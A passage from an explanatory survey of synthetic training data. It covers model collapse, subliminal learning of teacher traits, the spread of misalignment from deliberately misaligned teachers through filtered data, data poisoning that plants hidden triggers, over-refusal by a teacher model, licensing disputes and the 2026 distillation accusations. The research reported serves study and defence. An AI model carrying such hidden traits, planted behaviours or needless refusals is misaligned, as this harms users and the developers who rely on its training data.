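Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 38% on a set of programming tasks. The loss is harder to defend on contested questions, where several answers may be reasonable. On PRISM, a dataset of such questions, Think lost 78% of its variety.

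Turning off Think's written reasoning when it answered made the model less accurate without restoring its variety. The narrowing therefore appears to come from what the model learned, not from the format of its answers.

### Model collapse

Narrowing could become much worse if each generation of models were trained on the previous one's output. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training leads to model collapse, in which the rarest facts and styles disappear first.

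Rare material can be lost by chance when one model trains on another's answers. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 100,000 answers, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly generates 100,000 answers to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is $(1 - 0.00001)^{100{,}000}$, or about 37%. The successor would then have no example of the fact to learn from, and neither would the models that follow it.

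The result assumes a closed loop, in which one model's unfiltered output replaces the earlier data. Lambert recommends precautions that break this loop and cites work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues as evidence that synthetic data is safe to use at scale. If the original data stays in the mixture, every generation's training data still contains the rare fact. Using several teachers helps when they have different gaps, and removing duplicates stops common answers from crowding out the rest.

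This reply holds only if developers have real data that covers the rare material and can tell it from synthetic text, which is increasingly difficult on the web. Filtering removes only the errors that the filter can detect, and it cannot restore a fact that no longer appears in the data. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work and large experiments in which uncontrolled use of synthetic data caused models to lose skills.

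Training one student on Magpie data is a single step, so it doesn't create the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied. But a single step can still narrow a model considerably, as the 62% loss at SFT in Olmo 3 Think shows.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger kind of inheritance, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

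1. A system message tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher receives short lists of three-digit numbers and continues them.
3. Software discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student that starts from the same model trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system message.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

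Cloud and colleagues found that a student trained only on numbers from a teacher that prefers cats often names cats as its favourite animal. Students could also inherit harmful behaviour from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning.

In the usual explanation, the system message changes the teacher's internal state, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. Because the student started as the same model, the easiest way for it to match those numbers may be a similar internal change, which also affects what it says about animals. In support of this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students learn the direction in which researchers have shifted a teacher's internal activity.

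Nief and colleagues question how robust the effect is. Most experiments on open-weight models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each matrix of parameters $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of $r = 8$ means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

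The effect also depended on the system message in the test. In the wolf experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at rank 32, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned a wolf before training.

| System message in training | System message in the test | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 50.4% |
| Qwen's default | The same, but naming ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Qwen's default | Empty | 12.9% |
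| Naming ChatGPT | Naming ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| Naming ChatGPT | Qwen's default | 0.7% |

When the test uses an empty system message, the preference for wolves almost disappears. Even the 12.9% may not be left over from that preference, since changing the system message can itself change how often a model mentions wolves.

Some students still acquired a preference when the researchers left the system message empty in both training and testing. In that case, the preference depended on the tokens of the chat template, the only text common to training and testing. It disappeared when the researchers removed the template from both.

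### Whether it is an artefact

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper now looks too strong. They used the same learning rate, the setting for how far each update moves the parameters, at every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that students at the lowest ranks picked up the preference most strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trainable.

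But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that accounts for many lists at once. A student with few adjustable parameters, or with too many lists to memorise, is more likely to learn it.

They report each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their figures are closer to a worst case than a typical one. They also used the same system message in training and testing, so their results don't contradict Nief and colleagues' finding about context.

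A student can acquire a teacher's preference even when the two models don't share a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with very small models. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students acquired more of the preference than any control student had. When the two had different initial parameters and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, and their preference typically increased by less than one percentage point.

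Evidence conflicts on whether penalising changes to a student model during training reduces the preference it inherits from its teacher. Feng and colleagues found that penalising large parameter changes made the inherited preference stronger. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that penalising drift from the original model weakened it, provided the penalty was strongest early in training. The studies used different penalties and schedules, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. The second study also found that training on data from a teacher with no added preference can change how often a student names an animal, so experiments need a student trained on such data for comparison.

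### What this means for checking a dataset

People often check synthetic data by reading a sample or having a model read all of it, but neither method would find a love of cats in a list of numbers. Comparing the whole dataset with the original model's output might work better. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that copied only how often each number appeared in the teacher's output. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models but only 5% to 36% in another, so counting numbers would not always be enough.

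Testing the student after training is a useful second check, but the wolf results show that it can give false reassurance. A developer who trains with one system message and tests with another could miss a trait that users later encounter.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary instruction data instead of number lists. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions, from which a filter had removed anything about counting letters or spelling. Training on these answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a version that adapted only some of the model's layers. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

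The student learned a more complex skill, predicting the output of a small random neural network, only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student therefore seems to inherit less from published text than from direct access to the teacher.

These conditions partly match Magpie's. Magpie-Air's teacher and the student that Xu and colleagues trained both come from the Llama 3 8B base model, and the dataset has hundreds of thousands of examples. But Nief and colleagues saw no transfer of animal preferences in the closely related Llama 3.1. None of these studies tested Magpie's data, so whether it carries hidden traits is unknown.

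Traits can also survive filtering when the teacher and student come from different families. Conmy used Qwen3.5 9B to answer 20,000 of Olmo 3's requests. This Qwen model often denies documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors, but a classifier found only four examples that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. After training on the rest, a Llama base model denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, up from about 1%.

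This is probably not subliminal learning in the strict sense, since the models have different origins. Qwen's answers on politics in general may contain milder signs of the same attitude, which the classifier wasn't designed to detect. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5%. Deleting bad answers had failed, as it had with Gemini's confusion about the date, and in both cases adding better answers worked.

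### Refusals and values

SFT data strongly influences how safely a model behaves. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Gemini models that had gone through SFT alone scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests. If a teacher model writes the SFT data, the student might also inherit the teacher's values.

*DART* (2026) trained a student to reason about when demographic differences matter, and found that the student learned the reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made already aligned students more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that the prompt template could make this worse.

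The teacher isn't necessarily the cause in such cases. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can by itself erode a model's safety training, even when the data is entirely harmless. A fair test of the teacher's effect needs a second student trained on similar data from another source.

Students also inherit some parts of safe behaviour more fully than others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary chat models. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the chat models. But they protected private information better, leaking it 5% of the time in one test, compared with 22%.

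A student doesn't have to copy its teacher's excessive caution. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of AlpacaEval's 805 harmless requests. Its students, trained with a form of on-policy distillation, acquired its safety behaviour without the over-refusal.

The most systematic comparison of training methods concerns harmful values. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied both subliminal learning and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly elsewhere. They built a dataset of good and bad answers covering three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising).

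A model trained on bad answers for one combination of subject and task became misaligned on other combinations too. The misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad summaries of medical text.

The researchers then used these misaligned models as teachers. The students began as ordinary aligned models and trained on harmless requests, and a filter removed any misaligned answers by the teacher. For Llama 3.1 8B, these are the shares of the student's answers that were coherent but misaligned:

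| How the student learned | Varied harmless requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On-policy distillation passed on a lot of misalignment, even though the student never trained on the teacher's text. The teachers scored 83.3% on average, and the original model scored 6.7%. With another model, the researchers filtered out the student's own misaligned answers during training, but this did not change the result.

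The amount of misalignment passed on also depended on the requests. Mathematics problems passed on much less, despite supplying more than six times as many examples per round. Still, a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the problems' published solutions, which no misaligned model had written, had a misalignment rate of 21.8%.

These teachers were deliberately extreme, so the percentages don't indicate how much harm an ordinary dataset would do. More encouragingly, when the researchers trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher on the same varied requests, all three methods brought them back close to their original level. The students had gone through extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, so they may have been easier to align than a base model, which has no such training to recover.

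### Deliberate poisoning

Someone could exploit these effects by publishing a dataset that looks harmless but gives models a hidden behaviour. Researchers have measured this risk mostly with innocuous behaviours, such as switching language when a certain kind of name appears. In the clearest test by Dubiński and colleagues, a student trained on filtered number lists switched language for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and none with a male name. Its teacher had learned to switch for every female name.

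Rates vary widely with the training setup. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports rates between 28% and 70% in one experiment with 30,000 poisoned examples. In another, most fully fine-tuned students lost the behaviour completely as training continued. *Homeopathic Learning* also reports that adding clean data can strengthen the effect, so a developer can't rely on diluting a suspect dataset to make it safe.

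## Licences, terms of service and the dispute over training on outputs

Training on another model's answers can bring legal restrictions as well as inherited traits. A developer who downloads a synthetic dataset may need permission from both its publisher and the company whose model generated it, and their conditions may conflict. Courts have settled little about which of these conditions are enforceable. The issue also became political in 2026, when American companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of breaking such conditions on a huge scale.

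### Four layers of permission

Most people check only the dataset's licence. Common licences such as Apache 2.0 and CC BY permit commercial use, but publishers can license only the rights they hold. For a synthetic dataset, they may hold little more than rights in how they selected and arranged the text.

The model that generated the text may have its own conditions of use. Developers of open-weight models set these in a licence, which people accept by downloading or using the model. Companies with closed models set them in terms of service, which customers accept when they open an account.

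Most synthetic answers probably have no copyright owner in the United States. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that only a human can be an author, and the US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the result. But a model can reproduce a passage of human writing from its training data, and the writer's copyright still covers the copy.

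This distinction matters because copyright applies to everyone, whereas a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it.

### What the terms allow

In March 2023, the month Alpaca came out, OpenAI (2023) prohibited customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users of ChatGPT, contain almost the same wording. These terms also transfer to the user any rights that OpenAI has in the output, so a user can own an answer and still break the agreement by training a rival model on it.

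The *Terms of Use* do not define "compete". A free chat model from a university might count as competing, since some people would use it instead of ChatGPT.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses and developers has a similar ban, subject to a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) specified two exceptions: customers could fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and they could train models that mainly sort or classify data if they did not share those models. Under those terms, a laboratory could train a private filter on GPT-4's quality ratings, but the exception would not cover a published one.

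The 2025 agreement normally limits damages to the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, but this limit does not apply to wilful misconduct, so a deliberate breach could be expensive.

Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's terms for its Gemini programming interface contained similar bans in 2025. Open-weight licences vary much more, as those for Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron models illustrate:

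| Source of the outputs | May a developer train another model on them? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services | Not a model that competes with the provider |
| Llama 3 | Only Llama 3 itself and models derived from it |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Yes, but the name of a distributed model must begin with "Llama" |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Yes, with a notice such as "Built with Qwen" if the developer distributes the model |
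| Qwen3 | Yes, with no condition on outputs |
| Gemma 2 | Yes, but a student trained to perform like Gemma falls under Gemma's terms |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Yes, with no condition on outputs |

Meta relaxed its rule in July 2024, a month after Xu and colleagues released Magpie, so the main Magpie datasets come from models under the older, stricter licence. Gemma's terms, unlike the others, treat a model trained on Gemma's outputs as a derivative of Gemma, so Google's list of prohibited uses also applies to that model, even though it contains none of Gemma's parameters.

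### Tracing a dataset through the layers

Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated both the requests and the answers in Magpie-Pro, so no closed service's terms apply. Magpie-Align, the dataset's publisher, can license its own selection and filtering, but it cannot waive Meta's conditions. It also cannot rule out copied passages in the dataset, because Meta's training data is private.

Under the Llama 3 licence, a university may study the data and train Llama 3 models on it. A company may do the same and sell the result, unless it had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3 came out. Neither may use the data to improve a model from another family. The licence makes no exception for research, so this restriction, read literally, would cover the experiments in which Xu and colleagues trained Qwen models on Magpie-Pro.

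A developer who wants fewer restrictions can choose Magpie data from a different teacher. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining dataset of 211 billion tokens that includes Magpie-Phi3-Pro, whose teacher was Microsoft's Phi 3. That model's MIT licence places almost no limits on use. The researchers' rule was to accept synthetic data only if the model that wrote the instructions had a permissive licence and the seed text was permissively licensed or in the public domain.

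The rule is hard to apply consistently. The mixture also includes UltraFeedback, which contains answers from GPT-4 and instructions that ChatGPT wrote. Unless Nguyen and colleagues removed those parts, they broke their own rule, although they would not have seen a problem if they had checked only UltraFeedback's permissive licence.

Software can do some of the checking. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one service, lets customers restrict their requests to models whose licences allow training on outputs (Goyal, 2025, *Distillable Models and Synthetic Data Pipelines with NeMo Data Designer*). This filter covers the teacher model's licence, but not passages the teacher copied or the data its developer trained it on.

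### How often the labels are wrong

Developers often cannot rely on dataset licence labels. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of the licences were missing and over 50% of the labels were wrong. The wrong labels were often more permissive than the licences the creators had chosen.

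Labelling errors matter more when developers combine datasets. Suppose 95% of labels were correct, far more than the audit found, and the errors were independent. The chance that every label in a mixture of 20 datasets was correct would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Publishers may have become more careful since 2023, but even an accurate label records only what the publisher allows, not what the teacher's developer or a copyright owner allows.

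### Whether the terms bind people who never accepted them

Suppose a researcher collects GPT's answers through an OpenAI account and publishes them, and a company with no account trains a chatbot on the file. OpenAI might have a claim against the researcher, but it has no contract with the company.

Many AI companies do have accounts, which makes their position less clear. The *Terms of Use* define "Output" as what users receive in response to their own input, and the business agreement excludes responses to other users from a customer's output. On one reading, the ban covers answers that a company requested itself, but not those in a public dataset. Llama 3's ban has broader wording and covers any output of the model. A company that has accepted the licence might therefore break it by training on Llama answers that someone else generated.

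Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that such terms are enforceable even against people who accepted them. They argue that copyright mostly does not protect model weights or outputs, so there may be nothing to license. A company could still sue for breach of contract under state law, but federal copyright law overrides some state claims that would create a private substitute for copyright. They expect courts to be less willing to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful use. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order under these terms.

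American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a software licence that restricted commercial use of telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect them. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a contract claim over copied song lyrics. A court could therefore enforce a contractual ban on training or find that copyright law overrides it. OpenAI's agreements also send most disputes to private arbitration, so a public ruling may take a long time.

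### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google complained of a campaign that had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, as The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reported.

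Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much larger figures. The company alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Stan's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (2026) describes a further accusation, against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges.

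In a joint advisory issued in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused these four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

These quantities are plausible for alignment data but far too small for pretraining. OpenThoughts 3, a public reasoning dataset, has about 10 billion tokens, while the American open-weight model Inkling trained on 45 trillion, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude are half as many as the examples in filtered Magpie-Pro. The agencies' description could be right, because a few hundred thousand good examples can change a chat model considerably. But the volumes alone do not show how much of any model's ability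 came from Claude or GPT.

Outsiders also cannot check who sent the requests. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account information and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says the timing matched that company's public plans. The law and policy site Just Security regards OpenAI's disclosures to Congress as corroboration. But both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and neither has published the underlying records. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

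China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

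ByteDance seems to have taken a stricter view than the ministry. In 2023 its founder reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models, and Stan writes that several smaller Chinese developers accused of distillation have since overtaken the company. This fits the claim that distillation gives a large advantage, but the companies differ in many other ways.

The allegations also affect developers who have never used an American service. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under the MIT licence and expressly allowed others to distil it, so a dataset of R1's answers appears free of restrictions. If the agencies are right that DeepSeek trained R1 on American models' outputs, those outputs have indirectly shaped the dataset. The American companies would still have no contract with the dataset's users, but a cautious developer might avoid the dataset anyway.

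### Arguments for and against the bans

American developers say that bans on distillation protect their investment. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, arguing that Chinese companies could stay 6 to 12 months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if funding for AI falters. If rivals can copy new abilities that cheaply, developers have less reason to pay for creating them. But the bans also stop universities and small companies, including those that don't threaten developers' investment, from using the cheapest source of good training data.

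Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original, which could give governments and criminals dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, likewise presents the practice as a threat to safety and national security. Experiments on what student models inherit only partly support this concern, because distillation does not always weaken safe behaviour. The risk also depends on whether the developer publishes the student's weights, since people can then remove any remaining safeguards.

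Critics accuse the companies of inconsistency because the companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. When The Decoder reported that Google and OpenAI were complaining about data theft, it added, "yes, you read that right". Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

In the book case, as Willison explains, the judge found that training on books was fair use, a defence under US copyright law, but that Anthropic should have bought its copies. By analogy, a developer's use of fraudulent accounts to get Claude's answers could be wrong even if training on those answers is not. The companies' complaints combine the two issues. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to improve another model, and OpenAI's terms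 determine what it has authorised. This definition would cover both a company with thousands of false identities and a customer who opened an account honestly and trained a competing model on the answers.

Researchers openly use closed models to train their own. The chat model talkie, whose base model learned only from text published before 1931, was fine-tuned on synthetic conversations with one Claude model, and another served as a judge. Its weights were released under Apache 2.0. Few people would see talkie as a threat to Anthropic, but a rule against training on Claude's outputs would affect it unless the rule exempted research.

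Some companies now advertise that they avoid distillation. Microsoft said in June 2026 that it had trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model "without distillation from third-party models". Willison points out that Microsoft still trained the model on a huge crawl of the public web. Microsoft tried to remove AI-written pages from the crawl, which shows how hard it has become to avoid other models' outputs entirely.

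Ben Thompson, a technology analyst quoted by Willison, has proposed that US law make collecting data to train models fair use and, in return, bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. He argues that stopping distillation is nearly impossible, and that spreading what the large developers have learned would help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

The proposal would remove the inconsistency, but authors would lose their claims against AI companies. It might also be less effective than it sounds, because a company barred from forbidding distillation could still hide its model's reasoning or raise its prices, unless the law also addressed those tactics. Limiting the right to American companies would provide little protection, since if they trained open-weight models on Claude's answers, Chinese developers could download the results.

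### Bills and executive measures

In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation of American models, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the list for distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice.

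The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, without objection, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The report also describes criticisms of the bill. One is that it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service to define distillation, although companies write those terms and can change them at any time. Another is that it would create a public list of offenders without requiring much evidence beyond the companies' own accusations.

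Critics want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence in each case and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. Their definition would exclude ordinary synthetic data, including Magpie's, but cover the conduct Anthropic describes. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

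In October, Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides introduced a second, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from normal sharing among developers of open models.

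The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called for penalties on illicit extraction in a November report with the House's select committee on China. It found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customise. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, sees borrowing in both directions. The two kinds differ legally because the Chinese developers published their weights for others to use. The committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so that permission may narrow.

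### What European law requires developers to disclose

The European Union has concentrated on disclosure. Under Article 53 of its AI Act, developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation rules but must still publish the summary.

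The Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, where developers must state whether they created such data for training, or had someone else create it, and what kinds of content it includes. They must also name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate it and describe any others, such as their own unreleased models. A company that trained on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms would therefore have to disclose that or file a false summary.

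Developers do not have to publish their alignment data, and their summaries must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for that type of content. Alignment datasets are usually much smaller than this. One with a billion tokens would make up 0.1% of a trillion-token collection, so a developer could train on Magpie-Pro without naming it. Most people who fine-tune an existing model do not have to publish a summary, because under the Commission's guidelines the duty normally applies only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

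## What open alignment datasets let researchers find out

A few developers voluntarily publish their alignment data. Outside researchers have used these datasets to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and have found flaws the publishers missed. They have also found that removing the examples that seem responsible for a behaviour often leaves the behaviour in place.

### The main open datasets

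Much of this research uses datasets from Ai2 and Hugging Face:

| Dataset | Publisher | Size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT mixture | Ai2 | 939,000 examples | User requests from WildChat and OpenAssistant, public mathematics data, and requests that GPT-4o wrote to fill gaps |
| SmolTalk | Hugging Face | 1.04 million examples | Magpie conversations, editing and summarising tasks from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, public mathematics and code data |
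| Dolci Instruct SFT | Ai2 | 2.15 million examples | Much of Tülu 3, with more reasoning, Python and tool use |
| Tülu 3 70B preference mixture | Ai2 | 337,000 pairs | Answers from Ai2's own models and from others |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Ai2 | 259,922 pairs | Model answers, including 10,000 pairs with several turns |

Dolci, the dataset collection for Olmo 3, includes separate sets for reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues built these sets on other groups' open data, including OpenThoughts 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron post-training data.

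Models wrote most of the answers in these datasets and many of the requests. Many items, such as those from WildChat, pair a person's request with a model's answer, so it is hard to give one figure for how much of the text is synthetic.

Dolci Instruct SFT has about 140 times as many examples as the human-written Dolly and includes skills that Dolly barely covers, such as using software tools. Ai2 also publishes the training code, logs, intermediate versions of the models and the software it uses to test them. An outsider can therefore change one part of the process, repeat the training and compare the result with Ai2's model.

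Open alignment datasets still have gaps. The preference sets contain few human judgements, and Tülu 3 and SmolTalk are 95% and 99% English. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that publishers also say little about how they chose the proportions in their mixtures, so people can download a finished mixture without learning which alternatives its makers tried and rejected.

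### Comparing Tülu 3 with SmolTalk

Djuhera and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two instruction sets, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. They trained the same base models on each, with the same settings, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.32 with Tülu 3 and 51.38 with SmolTalk, up from 41.74 before this training. SmolTalk led to better results on most general tests and Tülu 3 on programming.

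Researchers had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct tag every example in the Tülu 3 and SmolTalk datasets, using an extended version of Magpie's quality and task labels. Over a third of Tülu 3 is mathematics, and 95% of its examples are single exchanges. SmolTalk has much more editing and creative writing, and 70% of its examples are longer conversations. The model rated over 80% of the requests in both datasets "good" or "excellent", and about 10% "poor" or "very poor".

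The researchers then used the tags to try to build a better mixture, starting with samples of about 100,000 examples from each set. Their first recipe kept only excellent requests with highly rated answers. With this mixture, Llama scored 48.76 on a programming test, compared with 50.61 for the Tülu 3 sample and 52.44 for the SmolTalk sample. The strict filtering had removed many requests for information, which contain much of the practice in following instructions. Adding back 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from the depleted categories raised the programming score to 51.22.

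The second recipe produced TuluTalk when applied to the full datasets. TuluTalk has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. Llama averaged 51.62 when trained on TuluTalk, only 0.24 points higher than with SmolTalk. TuluTalk also came first with four other base models, by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

That consistency makes chance a less likely explanation, but the tags may not account for all of the improvement. TuluTalk combines two datasets with different strengths, and a random mixture of the two might also outperform either one alone. In the smaller trial, neither recipe matched the average of the unfiltered SmolTalk sample. There is stronger evidence that a developer can discard more than half of the two million examples in the combined pool without losing performance.

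### Predicting what preference data will teach

Benchmarks can only detect changes that someone thought to test for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict changes in a model from the preference data before training on it.

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as an apology or bold text. The procedure has six steps:

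1. Train Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's instruction data, then train a sparse autoencoder on that model's internal activity.
2. Run both answers in every Dolci preference pair through the model, and record how often each feature is active.
3. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group represents a broader concept, such as refusing.
4. Sort the pairs into 512 clusters according to the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer is the chosen one.
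5. In each cluster, check whether a concept appears more in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset.
6. Discard any result that changes direction between two halves of the data.

For pair $i$ and a concept $m$ made up of the features in group $R_m$, the score in step 5 is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|} \sum_{g \in R_m} \big( \mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > \tau] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > \tau] \big)$$

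Here $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers on which feature $g$ is active, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if not. The prediction for cluster $k$ is the average score inside the cluster minus the average outside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar{u}_{m}^{\,\text{inside } k} - \bar{u}_{m}^{\,\text{outside } k}$$

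Suppose the concept of refusing has ten features. In one pair, six of them appear only in the rejected answer and one only in the chosen answer, which gives a score of −0.5. If the average score is −0.3 in this cluster and −0.05 elsewhere, the difference is −0.25, so training should make refusals rarer in answers of this kind. Subtracting the average from outside the cluster removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, chosen answers may activate more features of every kind because they are longer.

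To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method, which starts from the subject of the request, accounted for 58%. This version is meant to find rarer patterns, which often involve only about 0.1% of the data.

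The 90% figure applies to groups of features, many of which concern formatting and tone, and the test requests came from Dolci itself, so it does not mean that the method predicts nine out of ten changes in behaviour. Someone also has to work out what each group means. GPT-5-mini described the groups, and the researchers then read examples themselves.

### Compliance with harmful requests

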